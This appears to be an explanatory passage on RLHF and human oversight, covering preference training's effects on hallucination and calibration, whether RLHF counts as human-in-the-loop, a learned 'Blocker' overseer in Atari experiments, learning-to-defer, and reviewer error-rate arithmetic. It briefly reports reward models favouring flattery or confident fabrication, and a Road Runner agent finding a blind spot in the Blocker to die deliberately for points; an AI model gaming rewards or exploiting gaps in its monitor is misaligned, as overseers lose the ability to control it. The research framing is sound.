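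The clearest measure of errors was closed-domain hallucination. In a closed-domain task, such as summarizing a given text, the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3's outputs on these tasks contained invented information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. The invented findings in the hospital's referral summaries were the same kind of error.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from a model, are less clear. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the improvements "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following a prompt to answer "I have no comment" when unsure.

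The fall from 41% to 21% reflects the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, since GPT-3 had been through neither, so some of the gain may come from the demonstrations. The figures also depend on how well contractors spotted hallucinations. They could check fairly well against the input text, but any fabrication they tended to overlook would be missing from both the training signal and the count. Hosking and colleagues found that the online crowdworkers they tested overlooked factual errors.

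After RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original pretraining into the last stage narrowed the gap and worked better than raising β, but the models still lagged behind GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

InstructGPT also made mistakes that can be traced to how the contractors worked. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result could not be predicted accurately, then listed several possible outcomes. The researchers suspected this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Few of the training prompts contained a false premise, so the contractors had little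 chance to penalize answers that accepted one.

### Calibration before and after post-training

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by OpenAI, compares the model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, before and after post-training. Confidence was measured as the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pretraining, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

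According to the same report, the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF, though OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions. Post-training thus seems to have made the model better at avoiding common misconceptions but made its confidence less informative.

GPT-4's post-training combined several methods, so this comparison can't show that preference training caused the loss of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer by comparing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This result covers only one family of models, but *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025)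 also found that DPO-trained models had the worst calibration of those it compared across training methods.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* links calibration to the loss function. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a "proper" loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but DPO does not. The formula for the best model also suggests that preference training will worsen calibration. Suppose a question type has two possible answers, and the model correctly gives the first a 70% chance of being right. If raters favour that answer, its reward may be 1 higher than the other's. With β at 0.5, its probability then rises to about 95%, but it is still right in only 70% of cases, so the model has become overconfident.

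Developers can correct much of this miscalibration after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 25.2 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested on medical exam questions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and 21.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o in a separate test. Using pretrained models as a guide to correct the confidence figures reduced the gaps to 5.4 and 7.0 points, respectively. A hospital that sends low-confidence letters to a doctor would therefore benefit from asking whether its system's confidence figures have been corrected.

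### Human comparisons, AI feedback and automatic checks

The pipeline needs a reward, but it doesn't need a person to supply the judgements behind it. Developers now use at least two substitutes.

In AI feedback, a language model judges outputs by written criteria. OpenAI used a form of it to train GPT-4. It wrote a rubric, and GPT-4 used the rubric to sort answers into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. These classifications provided an extra reward during RLHF, both for refusing dangerous requests and for not refusing innocent ones. OpenAI introduced this partly because its instructions to human raters had left some cases underspecified. People still decide what counts as good, but they do so by writing rules and may never see the outputs that the model scores.

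The other substitute is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the output. For example, it can compare the answer to a sum with the known result or run code against a set of tests. Training then aims at an independent standard of correctness instead of anyone's preference. But the reward reflects only what the program checks, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning may earn the full reward. The method also doesn't suit tasks such as writing a condolence letter, which no existing program can grade.

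Most providers rely heavily on RLHF to align their models, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026). It adds that some use DPO and that one major provider uses Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback. It also finds little transparency about the process, so outsiders can't easily tell what share of any one model's reward comes from people. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes human preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in areas where no automatic check exists. It cites studies in which training on rubrics gave better results than training on preferences, for instance in following instructions. It also cites studies that used rubrics to generate artificial preference data, so preference data may contain fewer human choices than the name suggests.

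The source of the labels seems to depend on the type of task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the sources used in various tests of reward models. Tests that cover mathematics and code rely on verifiable correctness, while a test of general writing uses a single human's judgement. RewardBench V2, which covers areas including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, combines human labels, an AI judge and automatic checks.

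Factual questions fall in between. There is a right answer to when a person was born, but a program needs a record of it to check a response. *PretrainRL* (2026) uses such records without collecting human preferences. It pairs the true answer with wrong answers sampled from the model, treats the true one as preferred, and trains with DPO. Verifiable rewards are an alternative, but according to the paper they are too inefficient at the pretraining stage because the number of facts is huge.

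### Preference training and factual accuracy

Ordinary preference data can make factual accuracy worse. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Standard DPO frequently raised the hallucination rate, which went from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B, from 7.2% to 9.2% in Gemma-2-9B, and from 9.8% to 14.2% in Gemma-2-2B. The paper attributes this to standard preference training rewarding fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that a reward model trained on such preferences can score a plausible fabrication above an admission of ignorance.

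When the researchers changed the training to take account of factual correctness, hallucination fell in all seven models. The rate dropped from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B, with a slight loss of helpfulness, and from 29.0% to 15.4% in LLaMA-3-8B. The method was still a form of DPO but differed in what it rewarded, which is a good reason not to credit or blame preference training in general for a change in accuracy. All of these models are small by current standards, and the increases in hallucination under standard DPO may not carry over to the largest systems.

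Rewarding accuracy can encourage a model to leave things out, because the easiest way to raise the share of true statements in an answer is to make fewer statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) used DPO on pairs of answers in which one was more factually precise. The more precise answer was often shorter, so the researchers chose pairs of similar length to keep the model from learning to write less. Such omissions matter a good deal in referral summaries, because a summary can leave out an important finding without containing a false statement.

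The higher hallucination rates under standard DPO do not necessarily contradict the reductions that Kalai and colleagues cite. Some of those reductions were in the repetition of popular myths, which raters recognize easily.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models still guess confidently because of how they are tested as well as how they are trained. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A developer who picks the best-scoring version of a model will tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main benchmarks need new scoring rules, and that adding a few more hallucination tests would not be enough.

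### Errors within reach, and the single output

Preference training can reduce an error when raters notice it and mark the output down. In the hospital example, a rater who has the letter beside the summary can see that a finding is invented. Without medical knowledge, she is less likely to notice that the model has labelled an urgent letter as routine, and if she misses it, training may make that mistake more common. Training can also reward flattery or persuasive wrong answers if raters prefer them.

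Noticing an error is not always enough to correct it, because the model must also be able to produce a better output. For example, the starting model might give a person's correct birthday once in 1,000 attempts. If the right date has a reward 1 higher than every wrong date, and β is 0.5, the formula for the best model raises the right date's probability to only about 0.7%. Preference training is good at choosing among outputs the model already tends to produce, but poor at supplying missing facts. It could reduce this kind of error by rewarding "I don't know", provided that raters prefer that answer to a plausible guess.

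For RLHF to reduce an error, that error or a similar one must also appear in training. RLHF can fail to correct errors that rarely appear there, such as InstructGPT's trouble with false premises.

Even when all of this goes well, training does not guarantee that any particular output is right. The objective is an average over many prompts, so good answers to most of them can outweigh a bad answer to one. The exponential in the formula for the best model is never zero, so every output that the starting model could produce keeps some probability. In the worked example with β at 0.25, the probability of the invented finding falls from 60% to 3.5%. Over 1,000 such letters, about 35 summaries would still contain a finding that no doctor wrote, and the training does not identify which ones.

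## Whether RLHF counts as human-in-the-loop learning

Many machine-learning researchers call RLHF a human-in-the-loop method, even though the raters whose comparisons shape a model never see the summaries it later writes for real patients. People who write about law and oversight tend to reserve the phrase for someone who can act on the decision at hand. The two groups disagree about what the phrase means, not about how RLHF works.

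### Two arguments

The argument for counting RLHF runs as follows.

1. A system has a human in the loop if human judgements enter a cycle that changes the system's behaviour.
2. In RLHF, raters' comparisons train the reward model, and the reward model's scores change how the language model behaves.
3. So RLHF has a human in the loop.

The argument against starts from a narrower definition.

1. A system has a human in the loop only if a person can alter or stop the particular output before it takes effect.
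2. RLHF raters judge outputs made for training. They never see the outputs that users receive, and even in training the reward model stands in for them most of the time.
3. So RLHF alone does not put a human in the loop.

Both conclusions follow from their premises, and both descriptions of RLHF are true of a pipeline such as InstructGPT's. Whether RLHF counts as human-in-the-loop learning therefore depends on which definition one chooses.

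The word "cycle" leaves some room for a factual objection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as having a human in the loop who defines the objective and refines it iteratively. That description fits a developer who keeps collecting comparisons as the model improves, but it fits less well when a developer runs DPO once on a dataset that another company collected two years earlier. Anyone who excludes plain labelling from human-in-the-loop learning because the annotator gets nothing back from the model would have to exclude such a DPO run too.

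### Who classifies it which way

Surveys of machine learning mostly count RLHF as human-in-the-loop learning. Kaufmann and colleagues place learning from human feedback within human-in-the-loop machine learning. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) defines the field as learning in which an agent gets its data from interaction with people, and lists preferences between actions alongside demonstrations, corrections and critiques. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls RLHF a successful implementation of the idea. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is a little more cautious, describing RLHF as "closely related" to human-in-the-loop learning.

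Even authors who count RLHF as human-in-the-loop (HITL) learning tend to notice a difference. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish RLHF from more direct ways of putting a person in the loop because the agent does not have to wait for the human, who need not always be present. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) calls RLHF a prominent example of HITL but adds that developers often collect the feedback offline. *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (2023) contrasts ChatGPT's RLHF with its own method, which uses human feedback while the system is running and needs no access to the model's parameters.

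*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the strictest definition on the other side. Under it, a human is in the loop of a decision process only if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person. The paper compares this person to a gate. A person on the loop is more like a switch, since the output takes effect unless she intervenes. For example, a doctor is in the loop if she must sign every discharge summary before it goes out, and on the loop if each summary goes out after ten minutes unless she objects.

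Baum and Laux do not discuss RLHF, but their definitions clearly leave raters out of the loop. A summary reaches the patient's family doctor whether or not any rater is working, and no rater can intervene. At most, raters take part in one of Baum and Laux's looser forms of on-the-loop control, such as a periodic review that leads to retraining, or constraints set before the system operates. They count such constraints only if they suit a specific use and people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A hospital supplier that collects new comparisons of its summaries every month might qualify, but a single round of RLHF before the release of a general chatbot would be ordinary design.

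Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use a wider definition that still excludes raters. They define a human in the loop as anyone involved in "a single, particular decision" made with an algorithm, including people who only have the power to intervene and people who use it badly. In a note on the EU's data protection law, they contrast involvement while an algorithm is in use with involvement in its design or training. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise defines HITL as human oversight embedded directly in AI decision-making.

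Crootof and colleagues adopt their definition because it matches how lawmakers think, but they criticize it as misleading. People also choose the training data, decide what question the system answers and evaluate its decisions afterwards, and a regulator who looks only at the last person in the chain will miss them. In Crootof and colleagues' example of a lift, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared if the lift's task is to travel to the requested floor, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

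RLHF can be treated in the same way. If the process is the writing of one summary, the raters are outside it. If the process is the making of the model, they are inside it, and as a group they are even a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since without comparisons there would be no reward model. (Baum and Laux restrict their own terms to systems in operation.)

The broad definition, by contrast, may include too many people. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from in pretraining, so if any human influence on behaviour were enough, every language model would count as human-in-the-loop and the phrase would not distinguish one from another. Requiring active participation, as Mitchell and colleagues do, includes the raters but excludes the people who wrote old web pages.

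Some definitions shift between the two senses. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* first describes oversight of systems that run AI models, which seems to exclude raters, but then places that oversight at every stage from data collection to inference, which would include them. It seems best to keep both senses and specify each time whether the human contributes to training or reviews outputs.

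### RLHF and runtime review compared

| | RLHF | Runtime review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release, or between versions | After the model produces an output and before the output takes effect |
| Unit judged | Two or more outputs for a training prompt, compared with each other | One output for a real case |
| What changes | The model's parameters, and so all later outputs | That output only |
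| Human cost per output in use | Small when the model produces many outputs | The reviewer's time on every output she reads |
| Assurance for a single case | None, since training only makes errors more or less likely | A person has checked this case, though she may have missed the error |
| Typical failure | Raters prefer a wrong answer that looks good, and the model learns to produce more like it | The reviewer accepts a wrong output, or changes a right one |

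Whether RLHF takes less human time than reviewing every output depends on the number of outputs. Suppose raters make 30,000 rankings at four minutes each, which takes 2,000 hours. Spread over 10 million outputs, that is about 0.7 seconds per output, compared with perhaps two minutes for a reviewer to check one. But a single hospital that produces fewer than 60,000 summaries would need less human time to review them all than to collect the rankings.

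### One wrong dose

Suppose a patient takes 10 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. Her chart lists this dose correctly, but the model's draft of her discharge summary lists 10 mg once a day. If the draft goes out unchanged, her family doctor may prescribe seven times the right amount.

RLHF could have helped prevent this error only during training, using other patients' records. A rater sees two drafts for a training case, one with the weekly dose and one with a daily dose. If she has the chart and checks it, she prefers the correct draft. The reward model may learn from her choice and many thousands of others that a dose should match the chart. Training then makes such errors rarer, with the rate falling from perhaps 20 in every 1,000 summaries to 5. This patient's draft is one of those 5, but no rater will see it, and nothing marks it as different from the 995 correct ones.

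Under runtime review, a pharmacist compares this patient's draft with the chart before it leaves the hospital and changes "day" to "week". The patient gets the right dose, but the model is still just as likely to repeat the error. If the pharmacist is in a hurry and misses the error, the wrong dose goes out with her approval, which could make the family doctor less likely to question it.

### What goes wrong when people confuse the two

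A supplier may truthfully say that it trained its model with humans in the loop. A hospital manager who hears this might well conclude that somebody checks the doses, and decide that the hospital doesn't need a pharmacist to do it. Conversely, a pharmacist who assumes that her corrections teach the model may not report an error that keeps coming back.

The confusion also matters in law. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux say that, on a natural reading of this phrase, the restriction applies unless a human is part of the decision process. On that reading, a bank whose model refuses loans with no human involved in the decision could not defend itself by citing the raters who ranked the model's answers before release.

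Evidence about one arrangement doesn't carry over to the other either. InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks, which supports spending money on training data. The result doesn't show whether a doctor who reads drafts at the end of a shift will notice which ones are wrong, though somebody could cite it as proof that a human in the loop reduces errors.

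Mitchell and colleagues respond to the stronger claim that preference training will eventually make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this claim relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that users' preferences are a poor measure of how well anyone is overseeing a system. They accept preference training as part of an oversight system only if someone audits the approval signals against independent measures. Their position is reasonable, and the wrong dose that remained after training also supports it.

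### TAMER and DAgger

Several methods from robotics and game-playing are harder to classify. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a paper on self-driving cars, cites the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues as human-in-the-loop learning and divides human involvement into evaluation, demonstration and intervention. This division is useful here because only intervention always changes the machine's current action.

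In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches an agent act and gives it live positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing a button. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action it predicts will be rated highest. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that TAMER treats each signal as a sample of the action's full value, including its later consequences. A later method, COACH, treats the signal as relative to the agent's current behaviour. This suits a trainer who praises a clumsy attempt early on and ignores the same attempt once the agent can do better.

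Unlike an RLHF rater, the trainer in TAMER sees the agent's behaviour as it happens and can affect what it does a moment later. But she judges an action only after the agent has taken it, so she cannot prevent it.

DAgger addresses a problem in imitation learning. A program that has learned to steer by copying a driver will drift slightly off the driver's path, meet a situation the driver never demonstrated, make a larger mistake and drift further. In DAgger, the program drives, and an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The engineers add these labels to the training data, retrain the program and repeat the process. This is a real cycle, since the program's mistakes determine what the expert labels next. In the basic version, though, the expert labels recorded situations after the drive, so her answers can't correct that drive.

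*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, explains that a variant called HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over. When she takes over, she changes what happens on that drive and produces new training data.

### Blocking actions during training

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) let a person block a program's actions while it was still learning. The programs played three Atari games, and in each game the researchers defined one outcome as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, a human overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty.

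Each of these decisions also became a labelled example, which the researchers used to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the overseer. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at normal speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the system prevented every catastrophe, while programs with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The researchers also tested programs that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. These caused far fewer catastrophes than those with no oversight, but never stopped causing them completely.

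This is unusually direct evidence on the difference between a training signal and a check on each action. In Pong, the researchers traced the continuing mistakes to forgetting. Even after a program had mastered the game, further training could weaken its avoidance of the forbidden zone, and it attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to about 3 in 1,000 games, and when they also removed the randomness from the program's choices, it fell to zero. A language model normally isn't learning while in use, so it would not forget in this way, but it usually chooses its words with some randomness. The experiment also made the overseer's job easy, because the overseer needed no skill at the game, only had to see that a catastrophe was imminent, and could always prevent it at the last moment.

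The Blocker was less reliable in Road Runner, where the catastrophe it was meant to prevent was dying on the first level. A program could earn more points by dying at a precise moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the program reached a position at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

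Like a reward model, the Blocker is a learned substitute for human judgement, and a program optimizing for something else may find its weak spots. But the Blocker also stops individual actions, which a reward model does not do. After the handover, the Blocker checks every action in place of a person.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time, t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 gives about 4.4 hours. If the program had already learned to avoid catastrophes, they would have been rarer, with ρ at about 100,000, and people would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

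### Live corrections in robot learning

In HIL-SERL, a physical robot practises a task by reinforcement learning while an operator watches and takes over when it goes wrong. For example, if the robot is about to push a plug in at the wrong angle, the operator guides its arm to the right one, which prevents the failed attempt. According to *UniIntervene++*, the system stores these corrective movements in two collections of training data, one for human demonstrations and one for experience gathered during practice. Each correction therefore also helps to train the model.

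Another method, RLIF, assigns a negative reward when the operator steps in, so the program can learn from her objection even if her correction is not very good.

Watching the robot, deciding when to step in and supplying the correction take a lot of the operator's attention. *UniIntervene++* proposes a second AI agent that learns to do these things, with human takeover as a backup. As with the Blocker, a machine would then make most of the interventions, so calling the system "human in the loop" could be accurate at the beginning of training and doubtful by the end.

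### Ratings and edits as training data

A user who clicks "thumbs down" has already received the answer, so her rating can affect only later answers, and only if the developer trains the model on it. A user who picks the better of two answers shown by a chatbot is in effect an RLHF rater, except that the answers she compares come from ordinary use.

A reviewer's edit can also provide training data. When the pharmacist changes "day" to "week", the hospital can keep both versions as a preference pair, with the edited draft marked as better. A developer can later use such pairs directly in DPO, or use the edited draft alone as a demonstration in supervised fine-tuning. These pairs have some advantages over ordinary comparisons because they come from mistakes the model makes in real work, and from a person who has the chart and the training to read it.

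The reason for an edit can be unclear, though. A pharmacist may rewrite a sentence because the hospital prefers another style, and the stored pair does not record her reason. She may also add a fact she learned from a phone call to the ward. The preferred version then contains information that was not in the model's input, and training on enough pairs like this could teach the model to invent such facts. It would help if developers asked reviewers to mark edits that correct an error in the draft, and left edits that add new information out of the training data.

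Rare errors are a problem here too. If 5 summaries in 1,000 contain a wrong dose, pharmacists have to read 24,000 summaries to produce 120 corrected examples, assuming they miss none. They approve far more summaries unchanged, and a developer who also trains on those will be training on any careless approvals.

Some systems use human input to shape later outputs without changing the model's parameters. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* describes a translation project that stores annotators' feedback and retrieves the relevant parts to help a language model refine later translations. ARIA, the system in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, requests help from a human expert when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and adds the expert's guidance to a knowledge base.

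The cases can now be sorted by what the person's judgement acts on.

| Case | Does a person act on the particular output? | Does the person's judgement change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes |
| TAMER | No, the signal follows the action | Yes |
| DAgger, basic version | No, the expert labels recorded situations | Yes |
| *Trial without Error*, while the overseer watches | Yes | Yes, through the penalties |
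| *Trial without Error*, after the handover | No, the Blocker does | Indirectly, through the Blocker |
| HIL-SERL, during training | Yes | Yes |
| User's rating of an answer | No | Only if the developer trains on it |
| Reviewer's edit that nobody reuses | Yes | No |
| Reviewer's edit that the developer trains on | Yes | Yes, at the next round of training |

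## When adding a reviewer lowers the error rate

A reviewer lowers a system's error rate if she fixes more errors than she introduces. A good model produces far more right outputs than wrong ones, so even if she catches most mistakes, wrongly changing a small share of the right outputs can cancel out the benefit.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the model error rate. Let c be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she notices and corrects, and let f be her false-override rate, the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. After review, the error rate is

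e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − c) covers the errors she misses, and (1 − e)f covers the ones she introduces. The total is lower than e when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Adding a reviewer lowers the error rate only if she corrects more errors than she creates. The table uses illustrative numbers to work this out for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and makes 5% of correct outputs wrong.

| 1,000 outputs | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
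|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, everything reviewed | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| The hospital's letter-sorting model, everything reviewed | 80 | 48 | 46 | 78 |
| Strong model, everything reviewed | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| Strong model, only 100 low-confidence outputs reviewed | 20 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

The same reviewer, working equally well, removes 15 errors from the weak model's outputs but nearly triples the number of errors in the strong model's. Her break-even point is a model error rate of f / (c + f), or about 7.7%. Below that rate, reviewing every output adds more errors than it removes. To help the strong model, she would have to wrongly change fewer than 12 of its 980 correct outputs, a false-override rate below about 1.2%.

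The calculation assumes that she replaces each error she catches with the right answer. This is guaranteed when there are only two possible answers, since rejecting "routine" leaves only "urgent", but a wrong drug dose or summary could be replaced with another wrong one. If that happened in a quarter of her 60 corrections to the weak model's outputs, 100 errors would remain and the review would not have lowered the error rate.

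Like any single error rate, the calculation also counts all errors equally. A hospital can account for differences in harm by multiplying each side of the condition by the harm its errors cause.

Finally, the two rates have to come from the setting where the review will happen. A catch rate measured in a test where a third of the outputs are wrong may be much higher than the rate in a job where 2% are wrong, partly because people pay less attention when errors are rare.

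### Selective prediction

The last row of the table shows that a reviewer can still reduce the strong model's errors if she reads only its least confident outputs. Suppose the 100 least confident outputs contain 12 of the model's 20 errors. Their error rate is 12%, well above the reviewer's break-even point, so she removes more errors than she adds. If she also read the other 900 outputs, which contain only 8 errors, she would catch about 5 errors and introduce about 45.

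This works only if the model is less confident in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. The cases sent for review have to include at least 8 of the 20 errors. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the reviewed cases would include about 2, and review would raise the total number of errors from 20 to about 24.

A system that answers some cases and declines others is doing selective prediction. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces research on it to C. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a fixed penalty d to declining a case. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the model should answer only when p is at least 1 − d. With d at 0.15, it answers at 85% confidence or above.

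A variant called selective classification fixes the share of cases the model may decline, rather than the cost of declining. It suits a hospital whose doctor has time to review only 100 letters a week.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the model declines, as though whoever takes over were equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example where this goes wrong. A model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should have answered itself.

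Their alternative, learning to defer, takes the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. Mozannar and Sontag state the rule that minimizes errors. For a case x, the system should defer when

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

Suppose a model is 70% confident about both a skin referral and a heart referral, and the doctor is right on 60% of such skin referrals and 90% of such heart referrals. Chow's rule treats the two referrals alike, whereas this rule leaves the skin referral to the model and sends the heart referral to the doctor. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

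The researchers tested the idea on criminal records, to predict reoffending, and on health insurance records. A second neural network, given information the model lacked, stood in for the person. In one version, the researchers made this stand-in inconsistent by flipping 30% of its answers for one group, such as younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still beat either alone, because the system learned to defer mostly on the group where the stand-in was reliable. A model trained only to decline doubtful cases did not get this benefit. A less accurate partner can therefore be worth consulting, though real people's errors are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern.

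To apply the rule, a developer must estimate, for each case, how likely the model is to be right and how likely the person is to be right. The model's confidence provides the first estimate if it is well calibrated. The second requires records of the person's decisions on cases where the right answer is known. Madras and colleagues suggest that records from many decision-makers would be enough, since people tend to share weaknesses. The person may also have information that the model lacks, such as what a patient said on the telephone, so the system has to predict from the letter alone whether that information will help.

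Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together by adding "defer" to the list of possible labels. Each training case raises the score of the correct label, and also the score of "defer" if the expert got that case right. In use, the system defers to the expert if "defer" has the highest score.

In the ideal case, the scores are proportional to each label's probability and to the expert's chance of being right. Suppose a letter has a 70% chance of being urgent and a 30% chance of being routine, and a doctor is right on 80% of such letters. Dividing each figure by their sum, 1.8, gives scores of 39% for urgent, 17% for routine and 44% for the doctor. The doctor's score is the highest, so the system hands the letter over, as the rule requires.

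Training the two together matters most when the model is too simple to do everything well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model that can only separate cases with a straight line, and an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups. A model trained on both groups draws a line that suits neither. One trained alongside the expert can ignore the larger group and fit its line to the smaller one, where the expert needs help. Later research cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the approach to handle several experts, control each one's workload, and work when some experts' answers are missing.

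### When confidence is miscalibrated

Suppose the model reports 90% confidence on 200 letters of a certain kind but is right on only 70% of them, while the doctor would be right on 85%. The rule compares 90% with 85% and leaves the letters with the model, which makes 60 errors where the doctor would have made 30. An underconfident model hands over letters that it would have got right, which wastes the doctor's time, and she may change right answers to wrong ones.

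Language models tend to be overconfident, so the first kind of mistake is probably more common. A fixed quota is less vulnerable to this. If the hospital always sends the 100 letters with the lowest confidence figures for review, it doesn't matter if all the figures are too high, as long as they rank the letters in the right order.

Another remedy is to have the model offer a short list of labels instead of a confidence figure. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) builds these lists with a method called conformal prediction. A developer takes cases with known answers and records how much probability the model gave to the right label in each. The method calculates a cut-off from these records, and every label above the cut-off goes on the list for a new case. If the developer asks for 90% coverage, the list will contain the right label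 at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is badly calibrated, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones. In this design, the expert has to choose from the list, so she will get the case wrong if the right label is missing.

### Reliance patterns and synergy

Under deferral, either the model or the person decides. More often, a doctor sees the model's answer and combines it with her own view. The usual aim is synergy, where the final decisions are more accurate than the doctor's or the model's alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which this happens.

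They describe each decision with a three-digit "reliance pattern", which marks the doctor's initial judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, in that order, as right (1) or wrong (0). The table gives the counts for these patterns in two of the clinical studies they analysed.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone was right | 947 | 6,464 |
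| 101 | The doctor rightly kept her own answer | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | The doctor gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | The doctor rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | The doctor wrongly kept her own answer | 238 | 251 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
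| 000 | Everyone was wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

Synergy requires two inequalities to hold:

- 101 + 001 > 010 + 110, so that the final decisions beat the AI alone;
- 011 + 001 > 100 + 110, so that they beat the doctor alone.

The inequality for beating the AI is another form of the break-even condition. Patterns 101 and 001 are AI errors that the doctor corrected, and 010 and 110 are correct AI answers that she replaced with wrong ones. In the MRI study, she corrected 203 errors but replaced 249 correct answers, so the hospital would have made fewer errors by using the AI's answers unchanged.

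The conditions are simpler if the doctor always keeps an answer that she and the AI agree on. Patterns 110 and 001 then disappear, and synergy requires only that 101 outnumber 010 and that 011 outnumber 100. Campagner and colleagues call the first condition Human Correction and the second Algorithmic Correction. If the AI is also more accurate than the doctor, Human Correction alone is enough, because final decisions that are more accurate than the AI must also be more accurate than the doctor alone.

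A doctor can use an AI's advice sensibly and still make more errors than the AI would alone. Suppose she accepts the AI's answer in 60 of the 110 cases where she was wrong and it was right, and rejects it in 40 of the 50 cases where she was right and it was wrong. She makes the better choice more often than not in both situations. But she has corrected 40 of the AI's errors and rejected 50 of its right answers, so her final decisions contain 10 more errors than the AI's.

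### Seven clinical studies

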